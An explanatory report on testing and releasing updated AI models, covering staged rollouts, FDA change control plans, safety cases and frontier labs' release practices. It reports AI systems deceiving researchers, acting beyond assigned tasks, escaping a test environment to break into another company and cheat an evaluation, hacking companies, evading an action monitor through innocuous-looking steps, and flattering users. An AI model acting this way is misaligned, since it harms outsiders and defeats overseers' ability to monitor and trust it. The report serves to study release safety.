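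### Would a better indicator have been enough?

OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had research under way on related problems. If its release process had included a sycophancy test with a limit that blocked the release, the update might well not have reached the public. OpenAI has since started adding such tests.

But OpenAI already had other measurements that could not stop a release. Its blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while it used tests of deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. A sycophancy score used the same way might not have changed the release decision. Someone has to decide in advance what result will stop a release, and who can overrule it.

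A new indicator also covers only a problem that someone has thought of. The next update may have a different fault, as happened when mentions of goblins spread in ChatGPT's answers. A sycophancy score can itself become a target if a model learns to disagree with users in test-like questions but keeps flattering them elsewhere.

OpenAI therefore changed both what it measures and how it decides whether to release a model. It now commits to treating behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release, even when the A/B test results are good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release.

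It is hard to say how much weight testers' impressions deserve, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers disliked an update that turned out to be fine. If that happens with every second update, letting testers block a release because they feel uneasy would stop many good ones. Testers may also object to any change of tone simply because it is unfamiliar.

The shop could briefly delay a release when testers are uneasy about it. Suppose two testers think the new bot is too eager to please. They write 50 conversations in which a customer is wrong, for example about the return deadline, and colleagues grade the old and new bots' answers without knowing which is which. This takes a day or two. If the new bot gives in much more often, the team holds the release and adds the 50 conversations to its regular tests.

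## How can a system keep improving after release without losing its safeguards?

Tests can't cover everything customers will do, so a careful team treats the release as another test, which it can stop. For example, the supplier of the online shop's chatbot might offer a new model that explains returns of damaged goods more clearly. In a staged release, the shop gives the new model to a few customers first, rather than to everyone at once, and widens access only if the measurements stay acceptable.

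### One update, step by step

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline comparison | Saved questions that the new version gets wrong, and old attacks that work again | Anything the saved questions don't cover |
| Silent running | Real requests that slow the new version down or change its answer | How customers react, and what real refunds would do |
| Release to 1 percent of customers | Common failures, complaints and abandoned conversations | Rare, delayed or targeted harm |
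| Wider release with monitoring | Rarer failures and gradual changes in what customers ask | Failures that nobody reports or measures |
| Permanent test | The return of a failure that has already happened | New kinds of failure |

The team first tests the new version offline. Before it sees any results, it writes down which ones would stop the release. It then runs the old and new versions on its saved questions and attacks and reads the answers that got worse.

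The next step is shadow deployment, in which the system sends a copy of each real request to the new model but shows customers only the old model's answers. A program flags requests where the two answers differ, and people read a sample. The new model must not be able to take real actions, or a customer could get the same refund twice, so its refund requests go to a dummy payment account. Shadow deployment works less well for long conversations, because customers reply to the old model's answers rather than the new model's.

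The team then releases the new version to 1 percent of customers, chosen at random. It assigns customers rather than individual requests, so that nobody talks to both versions in one conversation. It compares their error messages, delays, complaints and graded answers with those of customers who still have the old version. The previous week's figures would be a poor comparison, because a sale or a postal strike could make the two weeks differ.

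If the numbers stay within their limits, the team widens the release to perhaps 5, 25 and then 100 percent, waiting at each stage. If a number passes its limit, the team rolls back. A leaked address should trigger a rollback at once, without a statistical test.

Finally, the team turns each failure into a permanent test. Suppose the bot told a customer that the return deadline for a scratched table was 40 days, when it is 30. If the team saves only that question, a fix that corrects only that answer will pass. The team should add versions with other products and wordings, along with a few cases where a longer deadline is correct, so that a bot can't pass by always giving the shorter one. It should also add attacks that got past a filter, and keep them even after retraining the filter.

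### How long should the first stage last?

Suppose 0.1 percent of requests fail with the old version, and the team wants to notice if the new version doubles this to 0.2 percent. The number of requests it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 0.001 and 0.002.
- 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the two versions are equally good, such a test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time.
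- 0.84 comes from a power of 80 percent. If the failure rate really doubles, the test detects it 80 percent of the time and misses it 20 percent of the time.

With these values, n = 7.84 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 requests in each group. If the bot handles a million requests a day, a 1 percent release provides 10,000 a day, so the first stage has to last more than two days. During that time, the new version would cause about 24 more failures than the old one, compared with about 2,350 more if it had been released to everyone.

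The team can shorten the wait to between one and two days by comparing the new version with all the customers who still use the old one. The rarer the failure, however, the longer it takes to detect a doubling:

| Rise in the failure rate | Requests needed in each group | Duration at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 2,300 | Under 6 hours |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | Over 2 days |
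| From 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | Over 3 weeks |
| From 0.0001% to 0.0002% | 23.5 million | Over 6 years |

These times assume that software can recognise a failure. If people have to grade the answers at one minute each, each of the two groups of 23,500 answers takes about 390 hours. For wrong answers, the shop might settle for detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent, which takes about 39 hours of grading per group.

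The calculation is also valid only if the team looks at the result once, at the end. A team that checks every hour and stops the release at the first significant difference will stop many good versions, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. Group sequential tests avoid this by dividing the permitted 5 percent chance of a false alarm among several planned looks, so each look requires stronger evidence.

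### Harms that a small release doesn't reveal

The last row of the table is the most worrying because a bot that leaks one address per million requests will probably leak none during a 1 percent release. The shop can't expect to observe such harms in time, so it has to prevent them by limiting what the bot can reach.

Changes that affect only a small group of customers are also slow to detect. If 1 percent of requests concern sofas, the new version gets only 100 sofa requests a day. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent among those requests would take 235 days.

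Some harm appears only after everybody has the new version. A customer who hears the wrong return deadline today may not find out until a parcel comes back five weeks later. To catch this, the shop can leave 1 percent of customers on the old version for two months after the main release, then compare the share of returns that ended in a dispute under each version.

According to *AEGIS*, the US Food and Drug Administration's adverse-event database can't capture a gradual decline in a model's performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event.

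Attackers may not show up in the early figures either. Someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63 percent chance of getting the new version on at least one of them. If they find a weakness, they have good reason to wait until every customer has that version before exploiting it. A first stage with no sign of attacks is therefore weak evidence that the new version is secure.

### What a rollback leaves behind

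A rollback restores the earlier software, but it doesn't recover refunds that thieves have already spent, take back an address disclosed to a stranger, or help a customer who followed bad advice about using a damaged lamp. The shop can make more mistakes reversible by holding each refund for a day before sending the money.

Rolling back also takes time, and OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. If the team changed the format of the order database for the new bot, the old one may be unable to read it. The old version may also lack a recent security fix. And if conversations with the faulty version have gone into the training data for the next model, the fault may come back.

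A shop that rents its model depends on the supplier as well. ETSI recommends that suppliers offer preview access and versioned APIs. An API is the connection through which the shop's software calls the model, and a versioned one lets the shop keep using one model until it has tested the next. ETSI also recommends that operators make sure they can restore a "known good state". These are only recommendations, so the shop's contract should state how long the supplier will keep old versions available.

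### Approving changes in advance

The shop can approve its own updates, but a company that sells medical devices often needs a regulator's permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally authorised a fixed version, and a significant change required a new submission. A manufacturer could therefore have a better model ready long before doctors could use it.

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for authorisation. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

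- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them and whether software will make them automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

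If FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without another submission. If a new version fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate the plan's limits.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
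|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms while the alarm still detects nearly as many emergencies | A claim that the software can now predict an emergency before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a particular group of patients | The same retraining, if the manufacturer judges the results against a different standard |
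| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of collapsed lungs |

In the first example, retraining accidentally gave the alarm a useful new ability. The manufacturer still can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The ventilator example shows that even a planned change is no longer permitted if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method.

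The guidance, which FDA (2025) has since reissued under the same title, is not binding. However, a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can end up selling its device illegally, and FDA may seize the device.

#### A lung scan reader and its second version

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. The first version uses only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first when these are missing.

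*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

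The versions disagreed on only ten patients. Since the second version was right about six more patients, it must have corrected eight of the first version's answers and gotten two wrong that the first had right. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11 percent of the time, so the study doesn't establish that the second version is better.

Under the plan, the update only had to be non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin of ten percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in the share of sick patients identified ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed easily. But ten points is a generous margin for software that identifies 41 percent of sick patients, because a version that fell to the limit would miss about a quarter of the patients the old one had found.

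Testing both versions on the same patients takes few resources and makes small differences easier to see. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that this is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every update, but acknowledge that it isn't an independent validation. If the manufacturer uses these 300 patients for every later version too, it may gradually select versions that happen to perform well on them.

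#### Few manufacturers use the plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 and found that only 43, or 5.4 percent, had such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers to adoption remain unidentified. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to know a year or more ahead what it will want to change.

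*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher figure, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 percent. If both counts were complete and used the same definition, only 15 devices would have received plans in 2023 and 2025 together. That seems unlikely, so the researchers probably counted differently. In both counts, most devices had no plan.

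The FDA still appears to favour change control plans. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* notes that the agency rejected a request to waive its usual review for software that helps detect abnormalities in scans, and interprets the refusal as support for the plans.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that screens job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined and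 documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no equivalent in the EU's separate rules for medical devices, so a manufacturer has to check each update against both. In the US, the FDA has to authorise the plan, whereas many providers of high-risk systems outside medicine carry out the EU assessment themselves.

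A company that buys a high-risk system can also take on a provider's duties if it modifies that system. The shop's chatbot is probably not high-risk, but the shop should be careful about modifying any software it uses to choose between job applicants.

The original 2024 text applied most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their product.

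### What counts as a major update?

For most other products, the NCSC and ETSI advice to test a major update as if it were a new version is voluntary. The NCSC advises this because changes to data, models or prompts can alter how a system behaves, so even a new one-sentence system prompt can be a major update.

An operator that follows the ETSI standard must also tell users before it updates a model, besides testing the new model itself.

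Neither document defines "major", so a company could call every update minor and never repeat the full assessment. The shop can prevent this by writing its own definition, which might include any new weights, new tools, wider permissions or new groups of users.

### Safety cases that change with the product

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. For a product that changes every week, developers have to show in the safety case which evidence each change makes out of date.

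| Claim about the shop's bot | Evidence | When the team must renew it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund can exceed €50 | Tests of the payment code | The payment code changes |
| The bot can't open other customers' records | A check of its database permissions | The bot gets a new tool or permission |
| Fewer than 1 percent of answers are wrong | 3,000 graded answers | The model, the system prompt or the customers change |
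| The team can restore the old version within 30 minutes | A timed practice rollback | The supplier or the database format changes |

New weights make only the third row out of date, so the team doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. Correcting a spelling mistake on the website doesn't affect any of the four rows. Monitoring can also show that a claim is wrong even when nobody has changed the software. If graders find that 1.4 percent of answers are wrong, in a sample large enough to rule out chance, the argument no longer holds and the shop has to act.

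The method depends on knowing which changes affect which claims. Suppose the bot gets a tool that issues vouchers. The €50 limit on refunds still works, but thieves may now take vouchers instead. Somebody has to notice that the list of claims is out of date.

People who want to release a product may also write a safety case to confirm what they already believe. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe. The shop should have someone outside the team look for reasons the claims in its safety case might be false.

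### When small changes add up

A product can slowly get worse even if every update passes its own test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

They measured each model by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update passed if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, each new model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. If a model starts at 90 percent on both, the results look like this:

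| Updates | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 10 | 83.75% | 83.75% |
| 20 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Each update meets the rule, but after two updates the model is worse on both measures than at the start. This decline happened consistently when Feng and colleagues compared each update only with the latest approved version.

Comparing each update only with the original version has a different weakness, because a model can lose nearly all of a large improvement without falling below where it started. In a second simulation, where the proposed models alternately improved and declined, this policy did about as badly as approving every update. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance in that simulation, so neither reference point works best in every case.

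Bad updates can also pass by chance. A team that tests one every week at the 5 percent level can expect to approve two or three a year. Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each update with every version approved so far and limiting the expected number of bad approvals over a period. This limit resembles an error budget, but each test uses up part of it. In the simulations, this approach prevented most of the decline and still let through most of the useful updates.

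*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the guarantee that such methods control errors holds only if all the data come from the same distribution throughout. That condition fails when a hospital starts to treat older patients or a shop starts to sell sofas.

FDA addresses part of the objection in its guidance by asking manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version, and to assess the combined effect of all planned changes. But the two comparisons can still miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model's sensitivity rises from 85 to 95 percent, then falls by two points in each of four updates, to 87 percent. If a drop of up to five points is allowed, each update passes both comparisons, although the device now misses more than twice as many sick patients as its best version did. To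 catch this decline, the manufacturer would also need to compare each update with that best version.

Comparing accuracy also can't detect tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together. The shop should therefore review the whole bot every six months and compare its permissions with those of the last version outside experts examined.

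## What do AI companies' releases show about speed and robustness?

The online shop decides how often to change its chatbot, but not how often its supplier changes the underlying model. The companies that train the largest models now release new versions within weeks of each other, so their records are the most direct evidence on whether fast release makes machine-learning systems less robust. These records are much sparser than Mozilla's, which cover hundreds of published flaws. Outside testers' dated statements about their access to a model are fairly reliable. Companies' descriptions of their own safety work are harder to check, as are anonymous complaints from staff, who may not see all the tests.

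### How often new models come out

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. By the end of that month, it had released two more GPT-6 models and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

These dates don't show how much changed each time, because companies choose what to call a new model. Frequent releases also don't require short testing periods. Mozilla released a new version of Firefox every six weeks but spent 18 weeks preparing each one, by working on three at once. An AI company with enough testers could similarly release a model every two weeks and test each one for three weeks, by starting each test before the previous one had finished.

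AI is also speeding up the research behind new models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that AI agents at OpenAI produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work. This figure doesn't measure how many releases failed. DORA's surveys have associated AI-assisted coding with less stable delivery, and faster programming doesn't by itself speed up checks that need human judgement.

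### How much time testers get

In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises complaints from people involved that testing had become less thorough and had too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Both articles are based on the same investigation, so they aren't independent evidence.

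Testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A test lasting a few days might have missed them, although today's testers have better automated tools and know more about what to look for.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development, instead of the finished model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished model. But the fine-tuning experiments showed that even a little extra training can change how a model behaves, so a company should at least repeat its automated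 tests on the final version.

Outside testers give more precise dates for their access to models before release. METR, a research group that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before its release and had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects similar statements from other reports. The most recent dates come from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology.

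| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Access one week before release |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of testing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of testing |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days of testing |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | Access 22 days before release, final report after 18 days |

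Testing time fell a lot after GPT-4, but these five cases show no steady decline since then. They are too few to establish a trend, and the two organisations test for different dangers.

Calendar time is also a rough measure of effort. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts. Seventy people working for two weeks put in slightly more time than five people working for six months. But more people can't always replace a longer test, because an attacker who learns from each failure needs time between attempts, and some laboratory studies can't go faster with more scientists.

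The time between test results and release also limits what a company can fix. METR delivered its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August, six days before the release. Six days is long enough to change a filter or a system prompt, but probably too short to retrain a large model and repeat the tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for preventing severe harm, responds directly to more frequent releases. Every model it covers goes through automated tests of dangerous capabilities. An internal advisory group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. This resembles the shop's division between weekly automated tests and occasional expert tests. The approach works only if the automated tests are good enough to show when experts are needed again.

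### What SecureBio caught before a release

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what testing can achieve in a few weeks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. It tested the same model with different safeguards switched on, so it could see what each one contributed.

With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. This was a regression, since earlier models that SecureBio had tested in the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused much more often. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the filters would have protected users even if nobody had noticed the regression.

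SecureBio found no clear jump in the model's biological capabilities, so a company that repeated its safety tests only when a model became more capable could have missed the weaker refusals. After a company repairs such refusals, new requests are a better test than the old ones, as they were for Gemini 2.5.

### Learning from users

OpenAI argues that frequent releases make its models safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says it once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump. That view justified extreme caution with early systems, and OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it believes the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

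Real use reveals problems that testers didn't think of, and gives society time to adapt to small changes. If a company kept five years of progress secret and then released it all at once, nobody, including its engineers, would have had practice with the intermediate systems.

But users suffer much of the harm that companies learn from. OpenAI learned to test for flattery after releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, but that release put the people who received bad encouragement at risk. Some of the people harmed never chose to use the product. If the shop's chatbot sends a customer's address to a thief, making the next version safer doesn't help that customer much.

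Whether the trade is fair depends partly on how serious and reversible the harm is. OpenAI says some future risks may be unacceptable despite the benefits, and that it might then test a model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for new ones, which limits what developers can learn from any release.

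The argument for gradual progress supports small steps, but not necessarily quick ones. Some mistakes, such as a wrong return deadline, take weeks to discover. If the supplier releases a model every two or three weeks, the shop may have replaced the faulty one by then. Engineers can learn from a release only if they have time to collect the evidence, understand it and change the next version.

### Why companies find it hard to slow down

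A company that delays a model bears the cost of the delay, and its rivals can use the time to win its customers. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars. To justify those valuations, they have to keep offering better models. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, which companies will have to earn back. Customers can also switch to models with downloadable weights, which may cost less to run.

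Companies don't always give in to the pressure to go faster. Mills points out that they could face civil or criminal liability for unsafe products. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, although this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

An agreement among companies could reduce the disadvantage of slowing down. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that agreement may be hard to reach. Each company would want to be sure that the others had stopped.

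Competition can affect safeguards as well as testing time. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a dangerously capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

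A reasonable argument for such a clause is that once anyone can get dangerous help from another model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still turn away honest users. However, being more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards is a low bar, and the least careful company could influence how careful the others have to be. Much depends on the condition about overall risk, and under the framework OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. A second unprotected model might add a lot of risk if it is easier to use than the first or reaches more people.

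OpenAI may change or remove the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was approaching the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. The 2025 version had said that OpenAI expected to update it before reaching that level. The revision was therefore planned, but it also meant that the company was rewriting its rules just when they were about to apply.

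### Safeguards that improved during fast release

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting past the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. This is good evidence that robustness can rise while companies release quickly.

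AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. It also found large differences between developers and between kinds of misuse, so the seven-hour figure doesn't apply to the whole industry. The companies were all releasing models quickly, which suggests that the effort each put into its safeguards mattered more than small differences in speed.

An attacker who spends seven hours finding a general method can reuse it for many harmful requests until the company notices and blocks it. Other attackers may be slower than AISI's experts, or may have more time and better tools.

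In its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI calls the model significantly more robust than its predecessors. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its own results don't show how the model would do against AISI's experts.

A more robust model can also be more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra is the first model the company has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a new model lets through a tenth as many attacks as the old one, but each successful attack does 20 times as much harm, the expected harm doubles.

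Stronger protection also uses resources that could have gone into new products. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes such safeguards as guiding the pace of development.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions. Gangwar, summarising the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that the model tried to deceive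 researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o although some testers were uneasy about it. This time, a failed test stopped a flagship model a few weeks before its planned launch, while rivals were releasing models quickly. So a release condition has held under commercial pressure at least once. OpenAI's releases didn't stop for long, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the announcement.

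OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how strict the condition was, by how much GPT-6.1 Astra failed it, or whether earlier models would have passed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the information OpenAI had released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

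It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI corrected the cause of the bad behaviour before the later release or trained the next model until it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that such training does not necessarily remove the underlying problem. Barez asked for evidence that improvements hold beyond those tests and for independent oversight of release decisions.

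An outsider can't judge a company's release process from one cancelled model. They would also need to know how many models the company released despite a failed test, and how many it delayed without saying so. Comparing companies by their announcements alone would be misleading if, for example, one announced a single cancellation after testing 20 models and another announced none because it fixed its failures before the public learned of them.

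OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the day before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, describes a trial in which METR and three other organisations work on site at the company. They examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The trial has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which matter because Mills reports that some evaluators are distrusted for their close ties to the industry. On-site access should help the evaluators see more, but the public will still depend on what they are free to publish.

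### When the public can't use a model but staff can

Cancelling a release keeps a model away from the public, but the company may still use it for its own work. A company has far fewer staff than customers, and staff are less likely to misuse the model. However, an agent working inside the company may be able to reach the company's code, its computers and the next model in training.

Companies have also run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warns that models inside these companies haven't necessarily had much safety testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring didn't flag what the models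 were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring Anthropic uses for public versions.

These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before any public release, so looking only at release dates leaves out part of the risk. The incidents happened in tests, however, so they don't show how often ordinary internal use goes wrong.

OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. A model like GPT-6 Astra has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and the company monitors everything the model does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which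 a model learns from scores for its actions.

OpenAI has also paused internal use of a model after incidents. In one, the model got around a scanner meant to check its actions by taking a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI then began monitoring whole sequences of actions and turned the incidents into tests. This is the same cycle of failure and repair as in iterative deployment, but the first users are staff instead of customers.

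Keeping a model internal also limits what the company can learn. Its engineers may never ask the questions customers ask, so the model can seem more reliable than it would be with customers. If the company releases the model after months of internal improvement, the public gets a larger jump at once, which iterative deployment is supposed to avoid.

### Could the effect of speed be measured?

These cases can't isolate the effect of speed, because almost everything else changed at the same time. Companies spent more on safeguards, attackers got better tools, and the models became more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure. If a new model does better in a safety test, the cause could be a longer test period, a better filter or an evaluation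 that has become too easy.

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours happened during a period of fast release, but nobody can observe how robust the second model would have been if its developer had waited another six months. The developer might have used the time to strengthen the safeguards further, but it might also have missed attacks that it learned about only because people were using the first model.

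An experiment could separate these effects. A company could give a randomly chosen half of its updates two extra weeks of testing, then count the serious failures in both groups after release. If 20 percent of the quickly released updates had a serious failure and extra testing cut this to 10 percent, the company would need about 196 updates in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even at 30 updates a year, this would take about 13 years.

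A measure that varies with every version would give an answer sooner. The same outside team could attack each update for a fixed number of hours and record how much work its first success took. The team would have to work without knowing which updates had received extra testing. It would also have to compare versions released at about the same time, because attackers will have better tools next year. The shop could run a small version of this experiment on changes to its own chatbot, without waiting for a new model.
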